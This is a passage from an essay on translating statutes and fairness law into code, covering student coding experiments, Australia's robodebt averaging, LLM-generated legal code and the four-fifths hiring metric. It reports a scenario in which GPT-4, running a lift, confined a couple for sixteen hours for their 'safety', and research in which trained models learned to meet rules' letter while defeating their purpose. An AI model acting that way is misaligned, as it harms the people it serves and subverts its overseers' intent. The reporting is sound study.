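No such test exists for "undue hardship", because judges disagree about it. Most federal appeals circuits follow the *Brunner* standard, which requires debtors to prove that repayment would leave them unable to maintain a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Two circuits use a more lenient standard, under which courts consider the debtor's past, present and likely future resources, reasonable living expenses and any other relevant circumstances.

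None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase and left users to judge their own hardship. One dropped it, so its tool treated all student debt as permanent. Two copied a definition from disability law that concerned employers. Three of the six teams that repeated the phrase had found the *Brunner* standard online but left it out, apparently because they thought being faithful to the statute meant keeping to its words.

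All six law students saw the ambiguity. One refused to settle it and had the tool send users to a lawyer. The other five students' teams made the courts' standards more definite so that they could code them, and all five ended up with something stricter than the law. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have released debtors who lived above it. One team's tool included the question "Would you be unable to afford food, water, or minimal basic necessities?" Judges don't require that much hardship, and they have accepted that a debtor may keep a pet or watch television.

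The law students chose the poverty line, a proxy with a threshold, because they thought a computer needed sharp categories, and a vague standard offers few clear cutoffs that favour the debtor. A precise rule could just as easily err in the debtor's favour, and Escher and colleagues leave open whether encoding generally makes law harsher. Still, in all five teams, the people who knew the law best made it harsher for debtors.

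### Between the lawyer and the programmer

In the mixed teams, the law student interpreted the statute and the computer scientist wrote the code, and each was reluctant to intrude on the other's work. Spoken instructions worked poorly. In one team, the law student explained that a "yes" to the first question ended the analysis, and the computer scientist repeated this back as an instruction to go to the second question. Five of the six teams then turned to a written plan. Most wrote an outline of questions with instructions for each answer, and one law student drew a flowchart.

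These plans reduced misquotation but left gaps. One outline listed the questions in order without stating whether a "yes" to the third should end the session or lead to the fourth. In other teams, the law student never wrote down how to handle a person with several kinds of debt, so the computer scientist guessed. The flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, and the computer scientist changed some of its messages and arrows while coding. Several law students had explained the law correctly in conversation, which suggests that the meaning was lost when they wrote it down.

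Once a plan existed, computer scientists treated it as the authority. Some followed a written instruction even after their partner had corrected it aloud. During testing, one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The computer scientist pointed at the outline and said that "if there's a problem, the problem's with the questions". The law student couldn't express the correction in the terms of the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged.

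Testing might have caught these errors, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in it. Another team found a fault, but it didn't reappear when the computer scientist tried slightly different inputs. Both partners then accepted that the tool worked.

The one successful mixed team worked differently. Its law student read out passages from court decisions about struggling debtors, and the computer scientist asked questions that changed the design. The law student also asked what each program file did and learned enough to write the final plan as pseudocode, with "if" and "else if" in the right places. The finished tool assembled its answer from separate advice on each type of debt. The successful pair of computer scientists also reached the answer by discussing it. One thought the three provisions depended on each other, and the other looked up the section and argued the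 point until they agreed.

Most participants were pleased with their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students would have put theirs on a website that advises the public. The researchers then asked whether participants would let court clerks without legal training record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen computer scientists said yes, but no law student did. Two of the computer scientists who refused had discussed the law at length with their partners, and one of them belonged to the successful mixed team.

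Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience, such as the makers of tax software. The participants were students or recent graduates who had only a few hours and didn't have to follow professional testing practices. Hackathons and small charities work similarly, so the setting is plausible, but a government agency should do better. The experiment also can't show whether a lawyer's presence helps a little or not at all, because only one of the six mixed teams and one of the nine others succeeded. It took place in 2021, and none of the teams had a language model to help them.

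### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme sought to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. It began in 2015, went online in full in September 2016 and ran until November 2019. The scheme had government funding, departmental lawyers and a pilot, although officials rushed it into operation.

Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on the income of that fortnight. The tax office's figures gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. In simplified form, the system filled the gap like this:

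```
if recipient supplies accepted fortnightly figures:
    income = those figures
else:
    income = employer's total / fortnights in the period
```

The second branch causes the harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives the benefit from the formula above, which is 600 dollars less half of any income over 200 dollars. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns 2,000 dollars in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

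| Dollars per fortnight | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 0 | 2,000 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid | 600 | 0 |
| Benefit due on actual income | 600 | 0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | 200 | None claimed |
| Overpayment inferred | 400 | 0 |

She received exactly what the law allowed. The system moves half of her later wages into the months when she had none, calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for 5,200 dollars. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which here would be another 520 dollars. If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread her wages over the right half of the year and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

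Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, points out that averaging works correctly only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and that the benefit rules had encouraged part-time and irregular work since the 1980s. About half of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. In the case that ended the practice, the government had claimed just over $3,200 from Deanna Amato, a former student. After she sued, officials asked her employers for details and reduced the debt to $1.48.

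The "else" branch counted a recipient's silence against them, much as the British Nationality Act program could have counted missing facts against the foundling. According to the overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that letters went to old addresses and that only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. Others confirmed the correct annual total online, without any warning that the system would average it and bill them. By late January 2017, the online version had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

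### A bug or a policy?

Robodebt did contain coding errors. The Commission found that the system sometimes deleted income people had already declared. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same earnings twice. It also mishandled certain allowances, and nobody had tested the screens on users before the launch. Better programmers with more time could have fixed these problems, but the woman in the example would still have received a bill for 5,200 dollars.

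Averaging was a policy choice. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that it might not be consistent with the Act, and a policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. Whiteford therefore argues that robodebt differs from most policy failures because the fault lay in the policy's formulation rather than its implementation.

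This is still a fidelity loss despite senior approval, because only parliament, not ministers or Cabinet, could replace actual fortnightly income with an average. The Commission noted that such a law would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received payments years earlier, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

The government's best defence was that it averaged income only as a last resort, when a person had been given a chance to supply better information and hadn't. A departmental lawyer endorsed this defence in 2017 without citing any provision or case. It fails on the arithmetic as well as the law, because failing to reply is not evidence of when a person earned their wages. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the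 same period. The Federal Court made a similar declaration that November.

Automation still mattered, even though officials had matched the same data for years and sometimes averaged income, often with the recipient's agreement. Before Robodebt, a mismatch prompted a compliance officer to look at the file and, if necessary, ask the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt treated the tax data as sufficient and sent 20,000 notices a week. The government eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of 1.751 billion. In September 2026, the government was preparing a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 victims from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

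One outside body, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the system's business rules, the written instructions from which programmers work, and concluded in April 2017 that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also wanted technical specifications to include, where possible, any group that a compliance programme is meant to exempt, so that the exception isn't lost when the policy is coded. The Ombudsman's mistake suggests that access alone isn't enough. The Ombudsman had the rules, and the statute was public, but the department had supplied a legal opinion that made the two appear to agree.

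Escher and colleagues, citing earlier research by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describe a public benefits computer system in Colorado that asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars". The word did not appear in any statute, regulation or administrative guidance, so the question did not come from lawmakers.

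## When a language model does the translating

A coder given the bankruptcy statute today would probably paste it into a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The coder could ask the model to write a program that then handles every case without the model. Or the coder could skip the program and have the model read the law afresh for each case.

### From statute to generated code

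People still do much of the work when a model writes the code. They choose the provisions to translate and gather any others that those provisions refer to. They also tell the model which facts the program will use and what to call them, and usually give it a few examples of statutes paired with finished code. A parser or compiler then checks the form of the model's code, but checking the content requires test cases or a human reader. The agency then runs the program without the model.

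Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) to measure how well language models turn statutes into code. They used Catala, a programming language that follows a statute's order of rules and exceptions, because lawyers and programmers had already published Catala translations, written by hand, of French law on housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. This gave them 591 provisions, of which they kept 89 for the final test. For each provision, a model received the French text and declarations naming the concepts and data types involved, and had to write the Catala code.

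The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without further training, showing it up to 16 worked examples with legal text similar to that of the new provision. They also trained eleven open models on 416 of the other provisions.

Four of their five measures compare the model's code with the human translation, called the "reference". ChrF counts shared strings of characters, and BERTScore compares meanings as another language model represents them. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one program's grammatical structure into the other's. CodeBLEU combines comparisons of wording, structure and the flow of values between variables. The fifth measure, valid syntax, checks only whether a parser can read the code without finding an error.

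| Model | Valid syntax | CodeBLEU | Tree edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 2.2% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4.1, 1 example | 46.1% | 39.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 16 examples | 88.8% | 52.2% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after training | 93.3% | 61.2% | 39.7% |

GPT-4.1 had probably never seen Catala, but it learned the grammar from a handful of examples. Lorenzo and colleagues think the Catala code it produces could already help a lawyer and a programmer who are coding a statute together, though they do not claim the code is usable as it stands.

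### Valid, similar and still wrong

None of these measures involves running the code. A program can be grammatical and still pay a student parent nothing instead of the correct 400 dollars. Some of the Catala code had tests with known answers, but they were scarce and covered whole programs, so the researchers left them for later work.

A measure of similarity to a reference can even rank the worse program higher. For a provision on the minimum wage, the best model wrote that a rate applied up to and including 30 April 2023, where the reference had "before 1 May 2023". The two mean the same, but the difference in form helped lower the CodeBLEU score to 91.9. For a provision on housing benefit, the model's code scored 95, although it kept a correctly copied table of amounts in force until the end of September 2023, nine months longer than the reference did.

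The model could not have worked out the right end date because the text it received didn't contain one. It supplied a date anyway. Sergot and colleagues also had to invent a date for their foundlings, but they told their readers they had.

The weakest of the four examples that Lorenzo and colleagues print concerns an article that refuses housing aid to people who rent out part of their home, unless the tenant is under thirty or is an elderly or disabled adult with a certain kind of contract. The model left out the exception, added a start date that appears nowhere in the article, and broke Catala's grammar. But the human reference also seems to contain a mistake, because the printed version tests whether the tenant is *over* thirty. If so, a model that read the article correctly would lose marks for it.

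### Running the generated code

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compared the answers given by official and model-written versions of Dutch legal rules. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check, for example, whether they must notify the authorities before putting up a wind turbine. The website uses sets of linked decision tables that experts wrote by hand. Graus had GPT-5.1 write new versions of 95 of these sets from the text of the Environment and Planning Act, and ran both versions on prepared scenarios. On average, they gave the same answer in 51 to 53 per cent of scenarios. This is poor, since 45 of the 95 only answer yes or no, and a coin toss would match those half the time. Some versions gave different answers despite closely resembling the official structure, while others gave the same answers with a quite different structure.

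Specifying the program's questions and possible outcomes in advance helped most, raising structural similarity by 37 to 54 per cent. Witt's coders also matched more often after agreeing on a vocabulary. But whoever chooses a question such as "is the rotor wider than two metres?" has already done part of the interpretation, so some of the model's improvement comes from human work.

Graus also mentions Singhal and Breaux, who used a model to turn American data breach laws into executable Python. They designed templates by hand for the parts of a legal provision and the links between them, and the model filled in the templates from the laws of 13 states. The results passed about 89 per cent of their test cases. This is consistent with the Dutch result, because the aim was to extract what the laws require of software developers rather than to decide anyone's case.

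All these scores probably understate what models can do now. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Graus switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning in case it interfered with the required format. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Catala benchmark with the models of late 2026. The syntax scores are probably the most outdated, because a model that can run a compiler can correct whatever the compiler rejects, though the compiler won't flag a missing end date or a doubtful reading. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which compares encodings by the decisions they lead to, cites a 2026 project on the EU's data protection regulation. The project's failures came mostly from choices about what to represent and how abstractly, and less often from faulty logic.

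Human reviewers miss errors too. When Wiles had an early 2024 version of ChatGPT translate four legal statements into logic, Wiles noticed three of its failures only while preparing the paper. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for generating legal code on a larger scale, treats each translation as the output of a random process. It cites work outside law in which researchers generated several versions and used logic to check that they were equivalent, which brought soundness to 99 per cent. But several versions can contain the same misreading, just as two human teams can make the same mistake.

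### A model that applies the law itself

An agency could instead give a model the bankruptcy statute, some court decisions and a debtor's file, and ask whether repayment would cause "undue hardship". Nobody would have to replace that phrase with the poverty line, as many of the law students did. The model could take into account a sick child or a job about to end, and the agency could add a new court decision without rewriting a program. The meaning of the phrase would stay open until a case arose, which is when Hart thought people could reasonably settle such questions.

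A language model may read the same rule differently from one case to the next. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that the same legal text produced different output on different runs, even with the settings that OpenAI recommends for reproducible results. If a model decides cases, two claimants with identical facts can get different answers. If it writes code instead, the variation ends once the agency has chosen a program.

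Models also make plain mistakes. In *Imprompt* (2026), three models worked through provisions of the US tax code step by step to answer yes-or-no questions about 276 cases. They answered 51.4 per cent correctly, and a majority vote among them was correct 59.1 per cent of the time. These figures count a failed run as a wrong answer, but tax is the field in which ordinary software does best.

A model may also apply a rule much more broadly than its drafters intended. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human being come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their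 own safety. Sixteen hours into the scenario, one of them was in tears, and GPT-4 still kept the doors closed.

### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues then measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. They took 56 principles from the "constitution" that Anthropic published for its model Claude and reworded them as rules, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models each read real chatbot conversations and answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule. Anthropic's principles are not statutes, but many are as open-ended as "appropriate accuracy".

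For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the replies. The panel split most often, on 94 per cent of replies, over a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The wording probably explains much of this disagreement. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and it is unclear whether the rule requires a reply on an unrelated subject, such as a soup recipe, to mention it.

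To measure the size of a split, the researchers used entropy. If a share *p* of the judges says yes, the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when one differs and 0.97 when they split three to two. The equality rule averaged 0.81 over 5,000 conversations, so three-to-two splits must have been common.

The disagreement was between models, so a test of a single model would have missed it. When one of the judges, Qwen2.5-32B, applied 12 different methods of interpretation to the equality rule, its answers hardly changed. An agency that changed suppliers could therefore change how its policy is applied, even if the wording stayed the same.

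### Reducing the disagreement

American judges read statutes using rules of thumb called canons. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on such methods and gave all five models the same instruction each time. Under "negative implication", for example, whatever a list leaves out falls outside the rule. "Surplus meaning" requires every word to add something, and "harmonization" reads the parts of a rule so that they don't conflict. The researchers tested the instructions on the five rules that had divided the panel most.

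| The response must ... | Entropy with no method | Lowest with a method | Highest with a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (harmonization or broad purpose) | 0.55 |
| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 |
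| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 |

Naming a method usually helped, but no method worked best for every rule, and a badly chosen one could make matters slightly worse. The judges still disagreed a good deal. The experiment has no answer key, so it can't show whether they became more accurate or only agreed more.

The researchers also tried rewriting the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and Qwen2.5-32B judged conversations under each wording using all 12 methods. One version of this procedure kept the wording on which the methods disagreed least. Another trained the small model, rewarding it for agreement among the methods and, to a lesser extent, for staying close to the original text. On five rules that had divided the methods, the chosen revisions cut average entropy, which had ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, to below 0.1.

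Some revisions also changed what the rule required. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty became a duty not to "promote or condone" them. A neutral history of torture might break the original rule but would comply with the new one. Most of the seven people who checked this revision thought it largely kept the meaning, though a lawyer would distinguish a duty to act from a duty to refrain.

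The version without a reward for staying close to the original went much further. It turned a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, and the selection step measured only agreement. People make the same kind of substitution when they choose a proxy because it is easy to check. He and colleagues conclude that a human should review the final rules, and concede that more consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author intended.

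### Borrowing the methods of judges

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want developers to make wider use of legal methods. They define legal alignment as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They object that companies now write most of the principles their models follow, often with little public scrutiny, whereas laws in a democracy ideally come from an accountable process. Where a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a case, a model could compare the case with a store of earlier decisions, apply canons that limit which sources it may consult, or turn to general principles such as fairness.

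They concede that obeying the law is only a minimum for good behaviour. In their view, AI systems could not yet make the complex value judgements that reasoning from precedent or principle requires, though they expect progress. They also note that developers must decide which country's law a system should follow, and that legal concepts such as intent may not suit software.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises the more basic difficulty that existing laws impose duties on persons, so an AI agent told to follow the law may have no legal duties to follow. Kolt and colleagues would avoid this by designing the system to do what the law would require of a human in its place, whether or not the law binds the system.

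Deciding which legal method the model should use is harder. Kolt and colleagues list several, including reading a text strictly and reading it for its purpose, but deliberately don't choose between competing theories of law. Yet the judges in the 56-rule experiment often reversed their answers when the researchers told them to read strictly or for purpose. Human judges also disagree about method, but they publish their reasons and a higher court can overrule them. A developer who writes "follow the purpose of each rule" into a model's hidden instructions makes the same kind of choice without either safeguard.

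### Reading too literally

The models on the panel mostly leaned towards a rule's purpose when nobody told them how to read it. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) addresses the opposite tendency, arguing that machines that read a rule more literally than its drafters did may find the loopholes before lawyers do. The essay begins with model checkers, programs that search for ways software could break a stated requirement. Microsoft used one to catch faults in the software that connects Windows to devices such as printers.

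A similar search could work on a statute. Suppose a law requires companies with more than 50 employees to provide parental leave. A program looking for the cheapest way to comply might propose splitting a company of 80 into two companies of 40. Under the text of the law, neither would have to provide leave, though a court might well treat them as one employer. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, course notes on an interview with Shapiro, the same tools can help people obey a law or get around it, and Shapiro considers this inevitable.

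In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings with rules modelled on social regulation. They trained language models in these settings using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out strategies and training favours those that score well. The models learned strategies that technically complied with the rules but defeated their purpose, and existing safeguards did little to stop them. In a social media setting, training produced a score about 25 times as high as repeated prompting did. However, the simulations had no judge who could reject such strategies.

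*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a German project that used language models to find many apparently unrecorded loopholes in German law. The project acknowledges that "courts absorb most exploits through interpretation" but suggests that cheap legal reasoning could produce more exploits than courts can handle. *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful that legal remedies can keep up if institutions prepare.

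Encoding a law weakens the defence further, because a program containing the 50-employee test passes the split company automatically, and a court may never hear the case. A system that applies the text directly could recognise the trick, but only if it has been instructed and trained to put the law's purpose above its wording.

### What an inspector can see

Generated code is fixed, so anyone can run it on an invented claimant, get the same answer as a colleague, and trace that answer to a particular line. But an inspector has to be able to read the language, and models make code much easier to write than to check. Encoding a section of tax law by hand takes hours, according to Lorenzo and colleagues, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. During manual encoding, a lawyer and a programmer also notice when a date is missing or two paragraphs conflict. A model can resolve these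 problems without flagging them. Even correct logic can become too complicated for people to follow, a problem TalksOnLaw raises in its summary of an interview with Shapiro.

A model that applies the law directly can produce an explanation in ordinary language, which a claimant can read and dispute. But the explanation may sound authoritative and still be wrong. Inspectors also have no finished rule to check in advance, so they have to find out how the model decides cases by testing it on many of them, repeating some with different wording, and starting again whenever the supplier updates the model.

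*Machina Pauliana* (2026) combines the two approaches for a part of Dutch insolvency law that lets people undo transactions that harmed creditors. People wrote the rules by hand in Catala. The language model decides only the open-ended terms, using court judgments that the system retrieves, and can cite those judgments to explain each decision. An inspector can check the coded rules once, then concentrate on what the model decided about each term and which judgments it relied on.

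## From non-discrimination law to a fairness metric

Developers and auditors often replace the duty not to discriminate with a statistic calculated from applicant data. The best-known one compares a tool's selection rates for different groups, and many people treat a ratio of at least 80 per cent as a pass. Neither American nor European law defines discrimination by that figure.

### What the law prohibits

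American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a manager throws away applications from women. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. A warehouse that hires only people over 180 centimetres tall, for example, will turn away far more women than men.

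A disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has three stages. The rejected applicants must first show that the height rule causes a disparity. The warehouse can then defend the rule as a business necessity, perhaps because staff have to reach high shelves. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that the warehouse refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would work equally well, such as a ladder.

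EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and employers can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. The European Court of Justice held that this would be unlawful if it affected far more women than men and the store could not justify it on grounds unrelated to sex. The Court did not give a number for "far more" and left the German court to judge the store's reasons.

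### Selection rates and error rates

A statistical test of a hiring tool usually starts with the selection rate:

selection rate = applicants selected from a group / all applicants from that group

The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, which makes every impact ratio 1. With S for "selected", it can be written as

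P(S | man) = P(S | woman)

Equalised odds also takes into account who could do the job. The tool must select capable men and capable women at the same rate, and it must also select men and women who are not capable at the same rate:

P(S | capable, man) = P(S | capable, woman)

P(S | not capable, man) = P(S | not capable, woman)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 60 of the men and 30 of the women could do.

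| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Tool A selects | 60 capable, 0 others | 30 capable, 0 others |
| Tool B selects | 45 capable, 0 others | 30 capable, 15 others |

Tool A makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalised odds. But it fails demographic parity, because it selects 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Tool B selects 45 per cent of each group and satisfies demographic parity. It fails equalised odds because it rejects a quarter of the capable men and none of the capable women. It also selects 15 women who can't do the job, but no men who can't.

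Better engineering can't remove this conflict. If a tool selects a share *t* of capable applicants and a share *f* of the others, and a share *b* of the group is capable, then

selection rate = f + (t − f) × b

Under equalised odds, *t* and *f* are the same for men and women. If *b* differs between them, their selection rates can match only when *t* equals *f*. The tool then selects capable and incapable applicants at the same rate, which makes it useless.

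Neither measure is a legal test. Rejected women could sue over tool A's impact ratio of 0.5, and the employer would then plead business necessity. The two sides would probably argue mainly about what "capable" means. Employers don't know how the people they rejected would have performed. Their records of past staff often consist of managers' ratings, which may be biased and may lack construct validity, meaning they may not measure ability at all.

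The employer can't solve the problem by giving women a lower pass mark either. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited job tests from using different cut-off scores for different sexes or races. A developer who satisfied the metric by improving the ratio this way would risk breaking the law.

### How four-fifths became a pass mark

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under them, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule helped them decide which employers to look at more closely. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

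In 2015 Michael Feldman and four other computer scientists turned the rule into a definition for any data set in which people receive a yes or a no. On their definition, a data set has "disparate impact" if

P(yes | other group) / P(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how the guideline became this formula. The formula leaves out the enforcement agencies and the word "generally", which turns a piece of evidence into a definition. It replaces selection for a job with any favourable outcome, which extends the rule to loans and bail. It also reduces the separate racial and ethnic groups to two, and uses the majority instead of the most successful group as the basis for comparison.

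The last two changes can reverse a result. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of white applicants, 60 per cent of Asian applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants. Under the guideline, the ratio for Black applicants is 30 / 60, or 0.5, which fails. If a developer combines equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants into one "non-white" group, that group's selection rate is 45 per cent and its ratio to the white majority is 0.9, which passes. The formula also can't detect a disadvantage to the majority. If most applicants are men, and the tool selects 30 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women, the formula gives 2, which also passes.

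The guideline applies only to rates *less than* four-fifths of the highest, while the formula also includes a ratio of exactly 0.8. The tool that selected 50 men and 40 women therefore meets the guideline but has "disparate impact" under the formula.

These changes are fidelity losses because nobody with legal authority decided on them. They spread when the makers of several fairness toolkits adopted 0.8 as a pass mark, sometimes for measures other than selection rates. Watkins and colleagues show that dividing by the highest group's rate would repair the comparison, but they still want computer scientists to stop calling the result "disparate impact", because the name suggests a legal finding that no such calculation can establish.

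### Two cases near the line

The ratio can also mislead when calculated exactly as the guideline describes. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply, and a tool selects 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. The ratio is 0.83, which passes. But if the tool treated both groups alike and selected 55 per cent overall, chance would typically produce a gap of less than one percentage point. The actual gap is ten points, or about 14 standard errors, so chance hardly explains it. If the tool had selected the second group at the first group's rate, it would have selected another 1,000 people.

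Suppose a small firm selects 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another. The ratio is 0.6, which clearly fails the test. But if the firm chose eight of the 20 applicants at random, the gap would be at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 65 per cent of the time. Moving a single place from the first group to the second would make the ratio 1.

The 1978 guidelines already addressed both problems. They let agencies treat smaller differences as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and disregard larger ones that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. A program that contains only the threshold omits these exceptions.

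A significance test can't replace the ratio on its own. With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance doesn't readily explain a difference between rates of 60 and 58 per cent, yet a court might think the gap too small to matter. Watkins and colleagues report that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, but that accepted tests occasionally give conflicting results, and the judge must then choose between them on the facts of the case.

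### What a court would still need to know

Watkins and colleagues use the example of women who want to become firefighters in Brooklyn. If these women took the fire service to court, they would first have to choose a comparison population, such as the people of Brooklyn, where the firefighters work, or of the whole city, where they come from. Some disparate impact claims have failed because the claimants chose too broad a population. The impact ratio counts only applicants, which removes this choice but leaves out any women who never applied because a job advertisement put them off.

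The women would also have to show that a particular practice caused the gap. The fire service could reply that the practice tests for strength the work requires, and the women could propose a fairer test that would serve equally well. Other areas of law raise different questions. A regulator may ask a lender whether it chose the least discriminatory of the models that would provide enough value. In a disability case, the question may be whether a reasonable accommodation, such as extra time in a test, would remove the disadvantage.

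The impact ratio does not show the relevant population, the cause of a disparity, its justification or the alternatives. It also does not measure disparate treatment. A recruiter who rejects one woman because she is a woman breaks the law even if the firm's overall ratio is 1.

Watkins and colleagues conclude that the metric is irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact. That seems too strong as practical advice, because they acknowledge that regulators with limited resources use the four-fifths rule outside court. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may attract an investigation that an employer with a ratio of 0.9 avoids. But a ratio of 0.9 is not a defence if someone sues.

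### Can anyone automate the judgement?

Drawing on case law from the European Court of Justice and national courts, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that EU non-discrimination law, by design, provides no static or uniform framework for testing AI systems, and that automating it may therefore be impossible. In *Bilka*, for example, the Court gave no number for "far more women than men" and no rule for deciding which business reasons are good enough, both of which a program would need.

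Choosing a metric also involves a value judgement. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates even when the groups differ in measured ability. Someone might defend this on the ground that unequal schooling produced the difference. Equalised odds lets that difference affect who is hired. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the assumptions behind such choices often remain implicit, both in computer science and in the reasoning of the European Court of Justice. A lawyer therefore can't simply tell a developer which metric is correct, because the case law may not settle which assumption applies.

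Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistical measure, conditional demographic disparity. It divides applicants into comparable categories, such as the jobs they applied for, and compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones in each category. This can reveal, for instance, that a company rejected more women overall only because more women applied for the jobs with the fewest openings. A judge would still decide whether the categories were appropriate and the disparity lawful.

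Defenders of the crude impact ratio can accept most of these criticisms. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool sees only that rejection, while the employer holds the records that would show a pattern. A published ratio gives applicants, journalists and lawyers somewhere to start. Publishing the ratio also requires the employer to collect figures it might otherwise never look at. Everyone can calculate it the same way.

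Human recruiters often leave less evidence. In a public comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, one writer complained that a recruiter typically scans a CV for ten seconds and records no reason for the decision. On the same page, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. No outsider could review that many decisions individually, but a simple ratio could show where to look. This works only if employers publish the figures and readers don't treat them as conclusive.

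### New York's law and its definitions

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made such figures compulsory. It prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The audit must assess the tool's "disparate impact" by race, ethnicity and sex. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

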